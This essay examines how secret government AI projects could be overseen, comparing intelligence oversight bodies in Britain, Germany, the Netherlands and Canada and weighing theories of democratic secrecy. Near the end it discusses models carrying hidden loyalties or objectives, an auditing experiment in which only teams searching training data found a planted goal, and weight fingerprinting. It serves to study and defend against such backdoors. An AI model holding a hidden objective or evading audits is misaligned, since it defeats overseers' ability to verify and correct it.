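Parliament leaves most oversight of intelligence to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which has nine members from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, the houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. The committee oversees MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence), GCHQ (electronic intelligence) and the intelligence units of three government departments, according to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025).

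Prime ministers can't always control the members they nominate to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair it. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the post with opposition votes. The party expelled Lewis from its group in Parliament, but he remained chair until 2024.

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the intelligence agencies must give Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee the information it requests unless a minister vetoes the disclosure. A minister may use the veto to protect sources, methods, particular operations or information supplied by foreign governments, if national security requires it. The committee may examine an operation only if the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks, or if the government volunteers the information.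 Members could therefore ask GCHQ how it had tested an AI model, but might have to wait to learn how GCHQ was using it against a foreign network.

The committee also can't summon witnesses. In early 2026 ministers were asked in a parliamentary question whether they would give it that power, and the power to punish intelligence staff who misled it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2013 act was designed to give the committee the access it needed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

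Before the committee publishes a report, the agencies can ask it to remove passages. If the committee refuses, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. The committee marks every deletion with asterisks. But it can't publish until the prime minister has confirmed that the report contains nothing harmful to the agencies' work, which gives the prime minister control over timing. In 2017 the committee began studying Russian interference in British votes, and its report came out only after the December 2019 election. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks the report's conclusions probably caused the delay, not the need to protect secrets.

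The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has recently complained about its lack of independence and resources. Its staff are civil servants employed by the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees. When Parliament expanded the committee's duties in 2013, ministers agreed to a staff of about 15 and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million, while annual spending by the organizations the committee oversees had risen by £3 billion over a decade. The committee reported that it had at times been unable to perform its legal functions and could not hire the technical experts it needed. In a 2025 statement, it repeated that an overseer should not be "beholden to" an organization it oversees.

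By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to the committee's request for more money and staff, according to Parallel Parliament. A memorandum with the prime minister lists the bodies the committee oversees. Governments had still not revised it after 12 years, although they had moved a good deal of security work into departments not on the list. Ordinary parliamentary committees cover those departments but can't routinely handle classified files.

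An AI project could easily fall into that gap. If GCHQ ran it, the ISC would have a clear role. In October 2026 a minister confirmed that the committee can scrutinise the National Cyber Security Centre as part of GCHQ (UK Parliament, *National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). But the government set up its AI Security Institute in the science department, which isn't on the list. The committee covers the Ministry of Defence's intelligence staff but not the people who buy and build its weapons.

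Parliament has recently given the Intelligence and Security Committee a role that would work well for a secret project. In February 2026 the Commons demanded the government's papers on Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Under an arrangement with the Cabinet Office, the committee considers any redaction proposed on national security grounds. In March it examined one redaction and ordered officials to make it (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's top official, wrote in November that further papers would go through the same process. So legislators can decide what stays redacted, at least when the Commons insists and the government needs its cooperation.

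### Judges who approve warrants

The United Kingdom also uses judges, both before and after an agency acts. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency generally needs a warrant from a minister to intercept messages or hack a device. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then agree that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. These two approvals are called the "double lock". In urgent cases, a minister can issue the warrant first and a commissioner then approves or cancels it, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office.

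Public authorities made just under 360,000 authorizations in 2023, and the commissioners refused few of the applications they reviewed (IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025)). Most authorizations never go to a commissioner, so the total reveals little about how strict the commissioners are. As with the American surveillance court, few refusals can also mean that officials fix or drop weak requests first. Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner, reported some areas of concern but a generally strong culture of compliance (*Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*). His reports go to the prime minister, who publishes them and can leave out sensitive parts.

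Commissioners have some control over the data used to train a government AI model, but no say over whether the government should build it. An intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep a large dataset that is mostly about people of no intelligence interest. After the agencies complained that this rule was slowing their work on machine learning, Parliament loosened it in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

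### Complaining without proof

The journalist who suspected that a secret model was reading her email would do better in Britain at first. She could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a panel of judges and senior lawyers set up in 2000, if her situation put her at risk of being a target. She wouldn't have to prove harm, as she would in an American court, and she wouldn't need a lawyer or a leaked document.

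The tribunal can demand the agencies' files. It hears some legal arguments in public by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the complainant's allegations are true and asking whether the conduct would be lawful. In February 2015 it ruled against the intelligence agencies for the first time, finding that GCHQ's rules for using data collected by the NSA had been unlawful because the public knew too little about them. It considered the problem fixed because the agencies had disclosed more about the rules during the case.

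A complainant who loses usually learns only that the tribunal has made no determination in her favor. That could mean nobody spied on her, or that someone did so lawfully. The tribunal can order an agency to destroy records or pay compensation. But it rules only on legality, so it couldn't help an engineer who thought a lawful training run was dangerous.

### Evidence that one side can't see

In other civil cases, the British government used to face the same choice as the American government, to reveal secret evidence or keep it out. Since 2013, a judge has been able to hold a closed hearing, in which the government shows the evidence to the judge but not to its opponent. A lawyer with a security clearance, called a special advocate, represents the opponent. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with the opponent.

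Ministers wanted the 2013 law partly because they had paid settlements to former Guantánamo prisoners instead of fighting their claims in open court. A closed hearing lets a judge decide a case that an American court might dismiss. But the special advocates objected to the law because they couldn't ask the one person who might know that an allegation was false. A special advocate for a company in Anthropic's position might not know which technical question to ask.

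British officials also neither confirm nor deny many intelligence matters, much as the CIA does with requests for records. If they denied false rumors and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones, so they try to give the same answer every time. The policy protects agents' lives, but it relies on judges trusting officials to apply it honestly.

In 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying an MI5 agent, known as X, who had violently abused his partner. An MI5 witness testified that the service had kept to its policy and never told the BBC whether X was an agent. But an MI5 officer had told a BBC reporter that X was an agent while trying to talk the reporter out of a story, and the reporter had a recording. In September 2025 the prime minister ordered Leveson to investigate the false evidence given to the High Court and the tribunal (IPCO).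 The judges had not caught the falsehood themselves, and a reporter's recording would rarely be available to contradict the staff of an AI project.

### The bomb that the cabinet did not discuss

British governments have twice carried out major nuclear weapons projects that almost no one in Parliament knew about. In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers met as a special committee and decided to build an atomic bomb. Attlee didn't put the decision to the full cabinet. Three months earlier two senior economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, had argued that the country couldn't afford a plant to enrich uranium for bombs. Attlee left both off the committee.

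In May 1948, a Labour member asked in Parliament about modern weapons. The defense minister replied that Britain was developing all types, including atomic ones, but refused to give details. Few members pursued the matter, and Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Winston Churchill, who had returned to office in 1951, found that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing.

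Attlee had reasons for secrecy. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear research in 1946, relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse, and the bomb plants would have been obvious targets. But these reasons don't explain why he kept the decision from his own cabinet, whose members already handled many other secrets. A prime minister can lose office if enough ministers resign, so the cabinet is the nearest British equivalent to the officials who threatened to resign over Stellar Wind. The ministers Attlee left out couldn't make that threat because they didn't know about the decision.

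### Chevaline: a billion pounds of improvements

In the 1960s Britain bought Polaris missiles from the United States for its submarines. The Soviet Union was building defenses around Moscow that might shoot down the missiles' warheads, so British scientists designed an upgrade called Chevaline, which added hardened warheads and decoys. Edward Heath's Conservative government started the project, and the Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it, although Labour had told voters in October 1974 that it did not intend to move toward a new generation of nuclear weapons. A few ministers made most of the decisions.

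In January 1980 Francis Pym, defense secretary in the new Conservative government, told the Commons that the project existed and would cost about £1 billion. An early estimate had been £175 million, but prices had roughly tripled since then, so the real cost had about doubled. Parliament had approved the money every year as part of larger defense totals. In 1982 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, condemned the failure to inform Parliament.

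Wilson and Callaghan could have argued that announcing the upgrade would tell Moscow that the existing missiles might not get through, which is a serious reason to hide the technical details. But Pym disclosed the project about two years before the first submarine carried it on patrol, and the deterrent survived. Secrecy also spared Labour leaders a fight with the many opponents of nuclear weapons in their party, who could have argued for spending the money elsewhere.

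Parliament has since improved its control of defense spending. The Ministry of Defence began giving the Public Accounts Committee regular reports on its largest projects. A 1983 law created the National Audit Office, whose staff can read classified accounts. They would probably notice if an AI project's costs rose as Chevaline's did, but the law forbids them to question the merits of government policy, so they could not report that the country would be safer without the project.

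Ministers can still hide a large program. In February 2022 a defense official accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. After the defense ministry found out in August 2023, it got a court order so strict that journalists couldn't even report that the order existed. The government then secretly began bringing thousands of Afghans to Britain under a scheme it expected to cost about £850 million. Ministers briefed Labour's defense spokesman, John Healey, but the order stopped him from telling his colleagues, and nobody told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

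The fear that the Taliban would hunt down people on the list justified silence at first, but the order lasted nearly two years, until a retired official found that the leak had probably added little to the danger. In August 2026 the Commons Defence Committee blamed "prolonged secrecy" and weak accountability, among other things, for turning the leak into a wider failure of government (Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026)).

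### Germany: judges outside the courts

Germany had to redesign its oversight after a Constitutional Court ruling on May 19, 2020. The court held that constitutional rights bind the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) even when it monitors foreigners abroad, and that supervision of this work was too weak. It required one body that could make final decisions as a court does, and independent staff who could check the agency's work more broadly. The Free Democrats' parliamentary group, FDP-Bundestagsfraktion (2020), also complained that the panel overseeing the intelligence services on behalf of the Bundestag, the lower house, told most members too little about them.

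Germany's Independent Control Council began work in January 2022 with 62 staff and a budget of €12 million, according to GUARDINT's *Independent Control Council*, an entry in a research database on intelligence oversight. Its six decision-makers come from the Federal Court of Justice or the federal prosecutor's office, and at least four must have been judges. The parliamentary panel chooses them from names proposed by the court's president, according to the English text of the law that GUARDINT provides. They have the independence of federal judges and work in groups of three that should change at least every two years (GUARDINT). Rotation makes it harder for an agency to rely on one friendly reviewer.

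On November 13, 2026, the Bundestag voted 309 to 190 to expand the agencies' powers and the council's role (*Bundestag beschließt Nachrichtendienstreform*, 2026). Under the cabinet's August bill, the BND could, with the council's approval, disable state-linked hackers' servers or sabotage a weapons facility in defined emergencies (Großwald, *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*). The council would also take over the work of the commission that had approved domestic wiretaps. The reform lets the domestic agency use AI to analyze data (beck-aktuell, *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen*, 2026).

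Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said the reform strengthened oversight by the council and parliament. Clara Bünger of the Left party thought it made oversight worse (Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). The press freedom group Reporter ohne Grenzen argued during the debate that the council was too weakly equipped for its much larger job. The council could refuse in advance to let German spies use an AI model to attack a server, but building the model would not need its approval.

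### The Netherlands and Canada

Since 2018, a three-member Dutch board known as the TIB has reviewed ministers' permission for the intelligence agencies' most intrusive methods, including hacking and bulk interception. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the agencies may not proceed. At least two members must have long experience as judges, and the third can be a technical expert. A second body, the CTIVD, inspects the agencies' work during and after operations.

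The Dutch agencies complained that approval in advance didn't suit cyber operations, in which a target may change servers overnight. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of the oversight from the board to the CTIVD and gave the CTIVD the power to stop an operation. The agencies can now appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Approval in advance would suit an AI project no better, because its staff might learn what a model can do only after training it.

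Canada concentrated on access instead. Its old review bodies could each examine only one agency, so they couldn't follow an investigation when one agency passed information to another. In 2019 Parliament replaced them with the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which may examine the national security or intelligence work of any federal department. It can see everything except cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' deliberations. Ministers may ignore its findings and recommendations. A separate Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain surveillance and cyber activities in advance.

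The table compares the bodies by their powers. The last column assumes that a government is building a frontier model in secret.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | When it acts | Can it stop a program? | Remit over the AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Prime minister nominates; both houses appoint | Agency files, unless a minister vetoes | Mostly after | No | Yes, if a body on its list runs it |
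| UK judicial commissioners | Prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister | Warrant applications; records during inspections | Before and after | Only the warranted activity | Only data or operations that need a warrant |
| UK Investigatory Powers Tribunal | The monarch, on ministers' advice | Files relevant to a complaint | After | Only unlawful conduct | Only if someone complains about an agency's conduct |
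| German Independent Control Council | Parliamentary panel | Surveillance orders and related files | Before and after | Only the measure it reviews | No, except some uses of the model |
| Dutch TIB | Lower house proposes names; government appoints | The minister's permission and the reasons for it | Before | Only the method it reviews | No, except some uses of the model |
| Canadian NSIRA | Cabinet, after the prime minister consults party leaders | Everything but cabinet confidences | After | No | Yes, in any department, if the work concerns national security |

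The British, German and Dutch bodies that can refuse approval were designed mainly to oversee surveillance. They rule on whether a particular intrusion is lawful, and none could refuse a training run because the model's safety tests looked weak. The British and Canadian reviewers who could ask about those tests have no power to halt the work.

Of these bodies, NSIRA would be the hardest to avoid by moving the project between departments, although a government could keep key decisions from it by putting them in cabinet papers. In its early years, it complained that Canada's electronic spy agency made NSIRA's reviewers ask agency staff to find documents instead of letting them search the agency's systems.

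## Can a secret AGI project be democratically legitimate?

A judge or committee that reads a project's secrets can tell whether the project obeys the law. Citizens might still ask why they should accept the project's decisions when they had no say in them and can't find out what they were. Political theorists treat this as a question of legitimacy, meaning a government's right to make decisions that bind people who disagree. A project could be legal and still lack legitimacy, for example if the law let officials hide it from the voters who would have to live with the results.

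Whether a secret AGI project can be democratically legitimate depends on what officials hide. In a hidden project, the public doesn't know that the government is trying to build AGI. In a project with secret rules, the government acknowledges the project but classifies its standards for stopping a training run, the list of people who may use the model, and the document stating whose orders the model should follow. In a project with public rules, officials publish all of these and the total budget, and classify only technical details such as the weights, the training recipe and exact test results.

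### Debating the reasons for secrecy

Dennis Thompson, a Harvard political theorist, set out the basic problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies that citizens would want can't work if everyone knows about them, yet citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about. Officials can't solve this by asking the public's permission, because asking would reveal the secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) explains that Thompson named this difficulty after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

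Thompson's solution was "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy", a phrase that Mokrosinska (2022) quotes and criticizes in *Necessary but Illegitimate*. Officials may keep a policy secret if they admit it, explain why, and let the public argue about whether the reasons are good enough. For instance, voters can decide that police may use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked. In 1996 Thompson and Amy Gutmann had written that secrecy must be necessary and that its necessity must itself be "the subject of public deliberation".

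A hidden project fails this test, since the public cannot debate the secrecy of something it has never heard of. A project with public rules could pass if Congress openly debated why details such as exact test results should stay classified. A project with secret rules is harder to judge. Officials could argue in public that publishing a safety threshold would help rivals, but voters would struggle to weigh that argument without knowing what the threshold measured. Thompson accepted that officials may reveal too little for citizens' approval to count. The White House seems not to have given even a public reason for withholding the text of its review framework in August 2026.

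### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed another test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples was a large state that believes it may absorb a small neighbor whose land it needs. If the state announced this principle, smaller states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the principle was unjust.

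The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the test applies to principles, not to individual actions. Police may therefore keep the date of a raid secret if they can openly defend raids of that kind. Passing the test doesn't prove that a principle is just.

Public reaction depends heavily on how broadly officials phrase the principle. Announcing "we will train a model that obeys the president even when a court objects" would cause an uproar, while announcing "we will develop AI to defend the country" would not, though the same project could be acting on both principles. No agreed rule settles how general the wording should be, so officials could nearly always find a version the public would accept. Publishing the project's rules would remove that choice, because the public could judge the wording that staff had to follow.

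The legal philosopher David Luban sensibly suggested that if publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only when the people who would defeat it have good moral grounds. Thieves would exploit a published list of the project's guards, but that doesn't make it unjust to have guards. But voters who blocked an AI model loyal to one politician would have excellent grounds for doing so.

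Kant's test has a weakness that matters especially for AGI. A ruler who is too strong to resist can announce almost any principle without defeating its purpose. If a project gave one government overwhelming power, the test would stop working, because the government's leaders could openly declare aims they had needed to hide while building the model.

Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, thought secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, and that people should keep this opinion fairly secret. Someone convinced that only a hidden AGI project could prevent a catastrophe might agree with him. But the argument relies on an enlightened few judging consequences better than everyone else. The officials running a hidden project would have trouble checking whether their judgment was better, since they would have shut out the people most likely to tell them they were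 wrong.

### Can voters consent to a deep secret?

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, contrasts deep secrets with shallow ones. When a secret is shallow, ordinary people know they are missing something and can roughly guess what. Most secrets fall between the two, and their depth depends on how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

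Pozen accepts that a democracy can consent to shallow secrets. Voters can agree in advance that officials may keep certain kinds of secrets, then judge the results. He thinks this kind of consent doesn't work for deep secrets. Officials who believe the public would approve can't test that belief without making the secret shallower. A law that let a few officials pursue policies nobody else could discover would also have no clear limits, and Pozen compares passing such a law to voting to give up the right to vote.

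A defender of a hidden project might still justify it with such a law, in which Congress would openly authorize AI projects whose existence the government would neither confirm nor deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar rule about individual documents could pass Kant's test if people had publicly discussed the grounds for it and someone checked how officials used it. Pozen's objection seems more convincing for AGI. An agency that won't confirm a document exists leaves most of its work open to debate, while this law would let officials make, without any debate, one of the largest decisions a government could make.

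On Pozen's account, the secrecy around a hidden project would become less deep if officials told the eight members of Congress who hear about the Pentagon's most restricted programs that it existed. Members of both parties could then object. But voters would still be paying for a policy they could not have anticipated, and they might attribute its effects to chance.

### The argument from necessity

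Pozen finds only one remaining argument for deep secrets, that a democracy must sometimes break its own rules to survive. Gabriel Schoenfeld, a writer on intelligence, used this argument in 2010 to defend the concealment of the Manhattan Project, calling self-preservation the "most fundamental business of democratic governance".

In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska argues that necessity can't give a government authority. If a grave enough threat suspends the rules, officials must decide how grave it has to be, and each new threat gives them a reason to lower the threshold. With AI, new intelligence about a rival's progress could give them such a reason every few months. She allows that breaking the rules may still turn out to have been worthwhile. She calls such an act "vindicated", a term from the philosopher David Owen, if the community later has no reason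 to regret it. The act remains unjustified, even though people are glad that someone did it. It is unclear who should make that judgment, and she considers both courts and the public.

She also rejects Thompson's solution because she thinks public debate can't turn a necessity into a rule. That seems too strong for ordinary secrets, since a law protecting model weights needn't suspend any democratic principle. Mokrosinska (2018) offers a better basis for such laws in an earlier article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, arguing that when a democracy passes a law defining what citizens may know, it also decides what officials may withhold. On that view, secrecy rules written by Congress would be easier to defend than the current ones, most of which presidents wrote.

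### Can overseers reassure the public?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that giving legislators and judges all the information they ask for would reassure anyone else, or that it should. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that lawmakers and judges usually lack both the relevant information and the ability to estimate the harm from disclosure. If a few of them were cleared to see the secrets, citizens would then have reason to suspect these overseers, because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books).

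Sagar also considered having neutral arbitrators decide what a president must share with Congress. In a post for The Page 99 Test (2013), a blog about books, he argued that nobody can objectively estimate the harm from a possible leak. An arbitrator who valued public participation would therefore decide differently from one who put security first, and politicians would eventually try to gain control of the position. In his book, he turns to the press and to officials who leak. Leaks can expose abuses effectively, but they are usually illegal, which weakens the leaker's claim to be acting for the public.

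Sagar's argument counts against even a project with public rules, since voters would have to take someone's word that the staff were following them. But it is strongest when overseers only ever report that all is well. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, and readers could learn something from that without seeing the secret evidence. Public rules make such objections easier, because an inspector could announce that staff had skipped a required test without revealing anything about the model.

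None of these authors was writing about AI, so the table's judgments extend their arguments to a case they did not discuss.

| Requirement | Hidden project | Project with secret rules | Project with public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson: public debate about the reasons for secrecy | Impossible | Possible, but voters would know little about what they were debating | Possible for each kind of secret |
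| Kant: a principle that officials could announce | Only if officials phrase it very broadly | Outsiders can't check which principle the staff follow | Outsiders can test the published rules |
| Pozen: no deep secrets | Deep, though less so if legislators know | Shallow overall, but particular rules could be deep secrets | Shallow |
| Sagar: overseers whom citizens have reason to trust | Citizens don't know that there is anything to oversee | Citizens must trust overseers about both the rules and the facts | Citizens can judge the rules but must trust overseers about the facts |

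### The case for legitimacy

Defenders of a secret project can start by pointing out that voters in a representative government mostly choose people, not policies, and leave those people to make many decisions that few voters examine. A president and Congress that approved an AGI project would have been elected, unlike the heads of AI companies. If the project went badly, voters could remove those officials.

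Secrecy could also serve citizens' wishes by protecting self-government as well as security, since a government that holds no free elections might otherwise steal the model's weights. Pozen accepts that officials have a respectable democratic claim when the public has authorized them to keep certain secrets, they sincerely and reasonably believe people would want a particular one kept, and someone reviews their decision afterwards.

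Democracies already accept nuclear arsenals on roughly these terms. Americans don't know exactly how the warheads work or where the missiles are aimed, and few demand to be told. But much else about nuclear weapons policy has been public. President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. The Senate has voted on arms control treaties, and in November 1982 voters in eight states backed calls for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

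The nuclear arsenal is a good precedent for classifying model weights but a poor one for hiding a project's existence. It gives some support to secret rules, because presidents have kept much of their guidance on using the weapons classified. But the public knows who can order a launch. Voters would not know whose orders an AI model follows if officials classified the document that states this.

### The case against

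Opponents can reply that AGI might take away the public's chance to judge the project later. If people lost control of the system, or a leader used it to seize power, there might be no free election at which to object. Less dramatic changes could also outlast the government that caused them. If AI had replaced millions of workers, or other countries had rearmed in response to the project, the next president could cancel the project but not undo those changes. Vindication has the same limit, since it requires a community still free to say it regrets what happened.

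Voters can't approve a project they don't know about, and their approval beforehand matters more when they may be unable to correct the decision afterwards. Irreversibility doesn't settle whether to go ahead, because democracies make other irreversible decisions, such as going to war, and refusing to build AGI could also be irreversible if an authoritarian government then built it first.

Secrecy would also stop the public from debating how much risk to accept. The philosopher Eric Boot made this objection to the surveillance that Snowden exposed. Reasonable citizens disagreed about how much privacy to give up for security, and the NSA decided for them. An expert might estimate that a training run carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, but couldn't use that expertise to determine whether beating China is worth the risk.

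An American AGI could change life in other countries, such as Brazil or India, but they would have no vote on it. Some democratic theorists think that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. No national project, open or secret, could meet that standard, and private laboratories don't meet it now. But if officials published the project's rules, foreign governments could at least object or bargain.

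The Gladstone AI proposal to use each new capability against rivals as it arrives seems to do poorly on Kant's test, because if Washington announced that principle, other countries would probably cooperate to resist it, much like the small states in his example. Resistance from neutral countries and allies would be stronger evidence that the policy was unjust than resistance from an aggressive rival, which would prove little.

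A hidden AGI project could not be democratically legitimate, even if people were later glad that someone had run it. A project with public rules could be legitimate if Congress had openly authorized it and could still stop it. Secrecy is defensible for narrow rules, such as the technical threshold at which a model becomes useful for building weapons, but not for rules about whose orders the model obeys.

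### Does public ownership bring accountability?

In 2026 people on the left and right argued about whether the government should own the AI companies. Some of the arguments for ownership also rest on assumptions about secrecy, which is a separate question.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, called for nationalization in October, and some readers thought he wanted a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing. He calls the issue a "sovereignty question" and sees the Defense Production Act as the way to win it. He also complains that most people can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether staff are building an extinction machine or just taking part in a fraud.

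If the government seized the AI companies, that would settle who controls them, but the public could see inside only if the new managers allowed it. A seizure under the Defense Production Act would put the president in charge of that decision. The public already owns the NSA, for example, and most of its work is still secret.

Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because companies built it from humanity's collective work. This argument is about who deserves the benefits, but officials could share the profits widely while keeping the project's rules secret.

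In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that, if the two companies fail financially, Congress should oversee their research as it does that of the national laboratories, while regulated utilities run the computing. They expect democratic oversight to make the most important models open and transparent.

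Public AI can be open. Switzerland, one of Schneier and Sanders's examples, released a public model called Apertus in 2025, along with its weights and training methods. But Apertus was well behind the strongest commercial models, so rivals had little reason to steal it. The other example, the American national laboratories, includes Los Alamos and Livermore, which do much of their work in secret. Schneier and Sanders would also steer the companies away from AGI, so their agency would have less reason for secrecy than the project that security advocates want.

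Some support for a public project has come from the AI industry. In March, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

In his R Street Institute essay against government ownership, Adam Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work and that government ownership could threaten free speech. He prefers to address AI's risks with broad taxes or general regulations.

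Thierer's approach relies on competitors, customers and regulators seeing enough of what private firms do to discipline them. Rivals and outside researchers can find some faults by testing products on sale, but they can learn much less about models that a company uses only internally or supplies for classified work. Eight companies already have agreements to put AI on the military's secret networks, so the public would face some of the same secrecy even if the government never bought shares in an AI company.

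Opinion polls could help only if pollsters asked about ownership and secrecy separately, because someone picturing the open laboratory that Schneier and Sanders describe and someone picturing Los Alamos might both say they supported a government AI project. Pollsters could also ask whether people would accept secret test results or secret rules for using the model, but they could not ask about a hidden project without revealing it.

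## What rules would keep a secret project accountable?

Most of the secret programs that went wrong already had rules, which officials avoided or interpreted in their own favor. A new safeguard is worth having if it would have changed what happened in one of those programs.

### Put the project in a public law

Congress could pass a public law that creates the project, states its mission and total budget, and lists prohibited uses. Legislators could then debate the project, unlike the members of Congress who unknowingly funded the atomic bomb and the members of Parliament who unknowingly funded Chevaline.

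Admitting that a secret organization exists need not reveal much. The U.S. government hid the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, from 1961 until 1992. The satellites kept working after the government acknowledged the office.

A public law did not prevent Stellar Wind. Congress declared in 1978 that its surveillance procedures were the only ones allowed, but Yoo advised that the president could go ahead anyway. Officials later relied on a secret reading of the Patriot Act. A law for an AI project should therefore require officials to send the oversight committees every legal opinion that interprets it, within days, and to publish the conclusions. Goldsmith found Stellar Wind's legal problems after three weeks of study, and a congressional lawyer with the same papers might have found them in 2001.

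### Publish the thresholds and the totals

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) proposes judging the review of private models that began in June by whether the public can learn what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the government will disclose afterwards.

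De Mooy's precedent is export control. For decades the government published the encryption strength or computing speed at which a product needed a license, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, the published threshold could be the amount of computing used in training, which a draft federal bill sets at 10²⁶ operations and the European Union at 10²⁵. De Mooy would treat such a threshold only as a first screen, because a developer can stay just under it, train a model more efficiently, or add dangerous abilities after training with little computing.

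She also wants reviewers to report each year how many models they reviewed, and how long each review took and its outcome. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the program back to Congress for renewal. These rules would have exposed much of what the White House withheld this summer, though not the test results.

One of her rules needs to be reversed for a government laboratory. She would allow a model's release if the review period ends without a decision, which protects a company from an endless wait. In a government project, the officials who benefit when reviewers make no decision also run the laboratory, so a missed deadline should stop the next step.

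An AI project's totals should include the plans that staff changed or dropped after someone objected, because a count of rejections alone can mislead. The surveillance court's low rejection rate suggested that it approved applications with little scrutiny, until its presiding judge counted the applications that had changed during review.

### Give overseers expertise and a vote

Senator Rockefeller understood in 2003 that he could not judge Stellar Wind without technical and legal advice. Several committees should each choose a few specialists to receive clearances, and the project should not be allowed to reject them for their opinions. More than one committee needs them because a single committee can become the project's ally, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did with the bomb program despite having its own expert staff. At least one committee, perhaps Judiciary, should have no stake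 in the project's success. Forethought also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress closed it in 1995.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require an expert board's approval before the main training run, the later training that shapes a model's behavior, and the model's first use by staff, and whenever the model gets access to new systems. Each time, engineers would present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

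She models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. That board lost its quorum when presidents left seats empty, and the *Slaughter* ruling would probably let a president fire members who can block a training run. Congress could still bar any large training run without a board vote, so that a president who emptied the board would also halt the project. A president could nominate compliant members instead, but a majority of senators would have to confirm them.

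Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. In January 2018 that inspector general, John Sopko, reported that the Pentagon had told him not to publish how many districts the Taliban controlled. The Pentagon called the instruction a mistake, and the figures soon came out. By the next year, though, the military had stopped collecting them. An inspector who can tell the public that information was withheld is valuable, but the law must also require the project to keep producing the records.

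### Set rules for the models and check them

Forethought's coup report recommends training government models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade the project's security or insert a hidden loyalty into a model. Overseers would see the complete rules for the models, and the public would see a version with sensitive military details removed. Engineers would also need to read the complete rules. Otherwise the project would repeat the Pentagon's mistake with its 1953 rules on human experiments, which were classified Top Secret and so didn't reach many of the researchers who were supposed to follow them.

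No one has found a hidden loyalty to a political leader in a leading model, so audits can't be tested against a real case. The closest evidence is an experiment cited by Forethought, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could search the training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. A legislator who is shown a demonstration, or an inspector who may only chat with the model, would be in the same position as the team that failed.

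Auditors must also know that the model they examined is the one in use. Forethought suggests computing a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and storing copies of the fingerprint in several places. Congress could keep one in a safe, because a thief could not use it to rebuild the model. The fingerprint would not show that the model was honest when the fingerprint was made.

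Investigators also need the records. Forethought's policy proposals would have officials log the government's use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. The CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes, and to prevent a repeat, the law should also ban deleting old versions of the models.

### Require several approvals and set an end date

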